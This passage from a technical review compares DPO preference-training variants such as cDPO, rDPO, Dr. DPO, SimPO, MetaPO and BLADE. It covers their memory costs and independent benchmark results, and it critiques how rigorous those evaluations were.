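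On a single 24 GB card, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model for mathematics took 20.30 GB with ordinary LoRA and 20.99 GB with Meta-LoRA, an increase of only 3.4%. The increase was 2.0% for a coding task and 3.9% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The 20.30 GB figure also supports the budget above, since 14 GB of frozen weights plus adapters and activations could plausibly reach 20 GB.

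Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 27.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 29.9% with learned weights. But it fell to 26.3% when the held-out set contained only final answers without working, so learned weights can be worse than none if the held-out set is unsuitable. All these results come from SFT. The 3.4% does not apply directly to DPO, because each pair's gradient combines two responses and the method would need vectors from both.

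### BLADE: a second model in place of second derivatives

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, avoid differentiating through training by keeping two versions of the model. A working version trains on the selected data. Every 1,000 steps, a look-ahead version starts from the same parameters and trains briefly on both the selected data and the held-out data. The score of a piece of training data is

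loss under the working version − loss under the look-ahead version

If the loss is 1.2 under the working version and 0.7 under the look-ahead version, the score is 0.5. A high score means learning from the held-out data also made the token easier to predict. BLADE computes the loss on only the 60% of tokens with the highest scores.

This is closely related to the directional derivative. If BLADE's look-ahead version took a single small step on the held-out loss alone, the score would be about the learning rate times G·g_i. It instead takes several steps and also trains on the selected data, so it can capture effects that one step would miss, without computing second derivatives.

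A second version of the model in full training would add 16 bytes per parameter if it stayed on the accelerators, which is 112 GB at 7 billion parameters and 1,120 GB at 70 billion. In BLADE, Wang and colleagues instead load the second version periodically, compute the scores for the next 1,000 steps and unload it. They state that this keeps peak memory at the level of training a single model, but give no figure in gigabytes. BLADE took 57% longer than ordinary training on all the candidate data for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 42% longer at 7 billion and 61% longer at 13 billion.

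BLADE selects tokens for continued pretraining, so its results are weak evidence of how well DPO would work with the same scores. The memory argument should still apply to DPO, because a developer could score each preference pair by its DPO loss under the two versions and store a single number per pair.

### GroupDPO: memory for groups of responses

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) addresses a memory problem, unrelated to learned weights, in some extensions of DPO that compare a whole group of good and bad responses to a prompt at once. The loss depends on all the responses together, so the usual implementation keeps every response's activations until the backward pass. In the paper's main experiments, with up to 16 responses per prompt, this exceeded the available memory.

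Splitting a group of eight good and eight bad responses into pairs limits memory use but produces 64 pairs, which require 128 passes over responses instead of 16. Leng and colleagues instead run all the responses through the policy once without storing activations. They use the resulting implicit rewards to calculate how strongly the loss depends on each response, then hold these numbers constant and train on one response at a time. The gradient is the same as for the whole group, and peak memory hardly grows with group size.

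The method could also save memory in ordinary DPO. Processing the two responses separately would roughly halve the activations if the responses have similar lengths, but would require one more forward pass. For a pair with a margin of 0.5, the constants are −0.378 for the chosen response's implicit reward and +0.378 for the rejected one's, and a pair weight w multiplies both. The preliminary pass would also provide the margins of a whole batch, which Dr. DPO needs to compute its weights, even when the program trains on one pair at a time.

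Leng and colleagues note that their version of the loss preserves only first-order gradients. A program that naively differentiated through a training step using this loss would get the wrong second derivatives, so the loss is unsuitable for looking ahead several steps. Learning weights one step ahead requires only G and the first-order gradients of the training pairs, so a developer could combine the loss with central differences in that case.

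## How the variants compare when others test them

Most of the results so far come from the teams that invented the methods. A team usually knows the best settings for its own method and spends less time tuning the baselines, so tests by outsiders are a better guide to whether a variant is worth the extra computing resources it needs. Outsiders have run few tests of the noise-corrected losses and almost none of learned weights.

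### Noise-corrected losses against plain DPO

Qu and colleagues tested four older methods as baselines for their own method, PACMR-DPO. They developed none of the four, but they had an interest in PACMR-DPO doing better. As with PACMR-DPO, they trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA adapters and flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random. They used the same flipped pairs, learning rate and β (0.1) for every method. They also gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, which a developer would not normally know. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won and lost against plain DPO on 800 prompts. The rest were ties.

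| Wins / losses against DPO | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% flipped | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14 / 36 | 11 / 36 | 11 / 26 | 19 / 39 | 14 / 35 | 13 / 22 |
| IPO | 10 / 52 | 13 / 41 | 11 / 24 | 18 / 52 | 15 / 38 | 12 / 23 |
| rDPO | 45 / 13 | 54 / 12 | 52 / 11 | 45 / 19 | 50 / 17 | 41 / 19 |
| Dr. DPO | 55 / 11 | 61 / 9 | 50 / 13 | 61 / 20 | 61 / 17 | 40 / 16 |

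On TL;DR, cDPO and IPO won 10% to 14% of comparisons, rDPO 45% to 54% and Dr. DPO 50% to 61%. Many of the comparisons that cDPO and IPO didn't win were ties. GPT-5.1 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders, and Qu and colleagues recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. With 40% of labels flipped, 63% of cDPO's comparisons were ties. If a tie counts as half a win, cDPO scored 38% to 43%, IPO 29% to 43%, rDPO 66% to 71% and Dr. DPO 68% to 76%.

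Ties with cDPO and IPO became more common as noise increased. Noise shrinks the best margin under the DPO, cDPO and IPO losses, so at 40% noise all three models probably stayed close to the reference model and wrote similar responses.

Wu and colleagues, who invented Dr. DPO, reported gaps that look much smaller than these, but they tested their models against the dataset's chosen responses rather than against DPO. On HH with 40% of labels flipped, their win rates ranged from 45.7% for cDPO to 61.7% for Dr. DPO. If the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, their win rates imply scores against DPO of 63% for Dr. DPO, 55% for rDPO and 47% for cDPO. In the same setting, Qu and colleagues' scores were 62%, 61% and 45%, counting ties as half wins. The two teams therefore agree well on Dr. DPO and cDPO, even though they used different models and judges.

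The shared β makes it harder to tell why rDPO won. In the running example, where 90% of careful labellers prefer one response and 20% of labels flip, the best policy at β = 0.1 shifts the log-ratio by 5.9 nats under cDPO, 10.5 under DPO and 22 under rDPO. Plain DPO would also reach 22 nats at β = 0.048, though the two match only for pairs with this strength of preference. Part of rDPO's lead could therefore come from moving further from the reference model, which a developer can also achieve by lowering β. Qu and colleagues did not tune β for plain DPO. They also did not report a comparison without added flips, so some of Dr. DPO's lead may be unrelated to noise.

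In the same results, PACMR-DPO, which learns its weights, scored higher in all six settings than Dr. DPO, which needs only one extra line of code. With ties counted as half wins, its lead was 6.5 points on TL;DR at 40% noise, 8.4 points on HH at 30% noise, and 0.2 to 2.4 points in the other four settings. The choice of 800 prompts alone gives each score a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

### Filtering, fresh responses and learned weights

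Li and colleagues compared MetaPO with several simpler ways to improve on DPO. The table gives raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 47.5% |
| Perplexity filtering, keeping 80% of pairs | 48.9% |
| RDO, weights from an outside reward gap | 49.1% |
| Curriculum based on each pair's initial loss | 49.2% |
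| FocalPO | 49.8% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 50.2% |
| MetaPO | 51.6% |
| Iterative DPO with MetaPO weights | 52.8% |

Iterative DPO is a version of online DPO that refreshes the preference pairs in rounds rather than continually. The developer collects a set of pairs from the current policy, trains on it, and then collects the next set from the updated policy.

Liu and colleagues describe in their survey how the pairs in a fixed dataset become less like the policy's own responses as the policy changes. Both methods address this with fresh pairs, but these require extra text generation and scoring, and any bias in the judge enters the data again each round.

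In this test, iterative DPO scored 2.7 points higher than plain DPO, but in the MetaAPO experiments, online DPO led plain DPO by almost 15 points on the length-controlled measure. Fresh responses probably added less in this test because this test's original pairs already consisted of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses, ranked by a reward model.

The gains from fresh data and learned weights partly overlap, although Li and colleagues describe them as additive. Adding the two separate gains to DPO's score would give 54.3%, but the combination reached 52.8%. MetaPO's lead over iterative DPO was only 1.4 points, and Li and colleagues do not give length-controlled scores for filtering or iterative DPO. The case for MetaPO is stronger for developers who can't generate new responses.

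MetaPO's inventors ran these tests, so they are not an independent check of the method. Some of the baseline scores may not come from new runs. Li and colleagues say they reimplemented FocalPO and SimPO, but their length-controlled scores for DPO, SimPO and FocalPO on Llama-3-8B match those in the FocalPO paper to the decimal, which would be unlikely if they were averages of three new runs. Qu and colleagues discuss MetaPO but did not test it.

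### Twenty variants on the same task

The broadest comparison of DPO losses comes from Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a single-author study unconnected with MetaPO. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. The pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K problems, and the measure was accuracy on the GSM8K test set. These are the results for plain DPO and six of the alternatives:

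| Loss | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 50.9% | 2.1 | +1.1 |
| cDPO | 50.7% | 1.9 | +1.0 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – |
| FocalPO | 47.0% | 3.3 | −2.7 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 |

With 19 comparisons, some differences would look significant by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO by this standard, and it performed worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, because changing the loss makes a difference of only about 1 point.

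The experiment is too small to support such a strong conclusion. With a standard deviation of 2.3 and this strict threshold, a test with five seeds would reliably detect only differences of roughly 8 points or more, not the 1 point that Li states. DPO-Positive's lead of 3.9 points could therefore be real.

A bug also made supposedly different seeds process the data in the same order. After fixing it, Li reran five methods with three seeds each. IPO reached 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.6, so IPO's advantage on this task looks real. The study is good evidence against very large gains from these losses, but not against gains of 3 or 4 points.

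The test is also weak evidence about resistance to wrong labels. Li flipped no labels, and answers to school mathematics problems are easy to check, so cDPO had little to correct.

### How settings and model size change the ranking

SimPO's poor result may be due to its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, but Meng and colleagues, who invented SimPO, recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. The target gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token is γ/β, so Li's target was 5 nats. With the same γ and β = 2, it would have been 0.25 nats.

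Yet with the same settings, SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters:

| Accuracy on GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

The larger model used LoRA and the smaller one did not, but LoRA made little difference when Li tested it at 3 billion parameters. Formatting explains part of the change, because the benchmark accepts answers only in a set format. When Li used a more lenient rule to extract answers, SimPO's accuracy at 7 billion parameters was 4.9 points lower, a drop larger than its lead over DPO. IPO and DPO also swapped order between the two sizes, so a ranking from a small model is a poor guide to the ranking at a larger size.

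*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives SimPO a fairer test, searching 32 combinations of dataset size, learning rate, β and γ for it on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Across 11 benchmarks, SimPO averaged 62.4% and DPO 63.4% on the same kind of data. Most of this gap came from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4% and DPO 36.1%. On the other ten benchmarks, DPO led by an average of 0.3 points.

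Whether SimPO or DPO scores higher on Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback depends on who ran the test. Meng and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO, while Li and colleagues reported 17.0% for SimPO and 20.6% for DPO. The difference between the two DPO scores is nearly as large as SimPO's lead in Meng and colleagues' results, which shows how much a comparison depends on the quality of the baseline.

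*Pre-DPO (2025)* tuned its baselines more carefully. For plain DPO, it first tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1.0, then four learning rates for each of the two best values. It tuned SimPO in a similar way, with 12 combinations of β and γ in the first stage. This takes many more runs than copying β = 0.1 from another paper, but without such a search a variant can win just because its default settings suit the model.

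Liu and colleagues compared the methods on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following and found no consistent winner. For the Mistral-7B base model after SFT, ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one stage, had the best average at 31.6%. DPO averaged 26.8%, SimPO 26.4% and Park and colleagues' length term 26.0%. For Llama-3-8B, SLiC-HF, an older ranking loss, had the best average at 35.1%, followed by SimPO at 34.7%, the length term at 34.4% and DPO at 33.9%. When training started from the instruction-tuned versions of the two models, DPO slightly lowered the average, from 34.9% to 34.2% for Mistral and from 38.6% to 38.2% for Llama. These tests do not measure which responses people prefer, but they can reveal declines in performance that a win rate misses.

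Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to remove some of these differences in set-up. They gave one-stage methods such as ORPO a separate SFT stage and added a β parameter, so that all methods had comparable settings. Results then depended most on whether a loss compares two responses with each other or scores each one separately, and less on the exact score it gives a response, such as DPO's log-ratio to the reference model.

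Better data may improve DPO more reliably than a new loss. *When Data is the Algorithm (2025)* changed only the preference pairs used in DPO training. Its curated mixture, UltraMix, outperformed larger individual datasets on a range of benchmarks. This fits Pan and colleagues' experiments, where better pairs raised DPO's win rate by more than 10 points without a change to the loss.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

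In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons, with 17 algorithms, more than 3,500 training runs and over 30,000 hours on Google's TPUs. They gave every algorithm the same compute budget and tried three values for each of three settings, which they chose after consulting the methods' inventors. The models had 2 billion parameters, and the tasks were TL;DR and HH.

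DPO and IPO finished in the top group, along with three methods that learn from rewards:

- REINFORCE, which makes responses more likely in proportion to their reward
- GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt
- best-of-N cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of several samples

This group did not include PPO. IPO did well here but lost heavily to DPO when Qu and colleagues tested it without tuning it separately.

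The study is too imprecise to rank the methods in the top group. Its judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, was only about 70% accurate and compared responses to 200 prompts. If the judge's errors are random, true win rates of 70% and 60% would appear as 58% and 54%, and the margin of error on each is about 7 points. Spangher and colleagues also used an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training, so their result does not show that DPO on a fixed dataset would do as well.

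Li found a clearer advantage for reinforcement learning on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, but it did not hold at every size or on other tasks. A form of GRPO reached 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO, and took about six times as long as SFT. At 0.5 billion parameters it reached 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%. Li suggests that the larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. On MATH, a set of harder problems, GRPO, DPO, SFT and two other methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li did not run reinforcement learning at 3 or 7 billion parameters.

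### Random flips and real disagreement

Flipping labels at random allows controlled tests because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong, but it also satisfies rDPO's main assumption, that errors are random. Real errors often follow a pattern, and rDPO did worse than plain DPO when the FA-DPO team flipped labels according to a pattern. rDPO's good results in Qu and colleagues' test may therefore not carry over to labels from a judge who consistently favours long answers.

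A more realistic test would keep the original labels and use a dataset in which several people labelled each pair. Each method could train on one person's label, and the other people's labels would show which preferences it had learned correctly. The test would include near-ties and differences in taste as well as mistakes.

Many noise experiments also measure preference accuracy instead of the quality of generated text. The two can diverge, as they did in the inventors' own tests of FA-DPO and Dr. DPO.

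### Judges, seeds and older models

Qu and colleagues avoided this problem by judging generated responses, but they used a single judge model and did not control for length. Swapping the order of the responses removes a judge's bias towards whichever comes first, but not a bias towards longer responses, which is the same in both orders.

Their use of a single seed is another weakness, and Li's results show how misleading single runs can be. If 19 variants were all exactly as good as DPO, and each had one run with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the highest score would be expected to exceed DPO's true average by about 4 points. A gain of that size from one run is weak evidence that a variant is better, especially if its inventors tried several versions before choosing which to publish.

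Most of the models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B date from 2023, and Llama-3-8B from 2024. MetaPO's tests at 70 billion parameters are an exception, but its inventors ran them. Developers now often follow DPO with reinforcement learning, as in Olmo 3, but these comparisons measure the model immediately after preference training. Later reinforcement learning could erase or increase a small advantage from a better loss.
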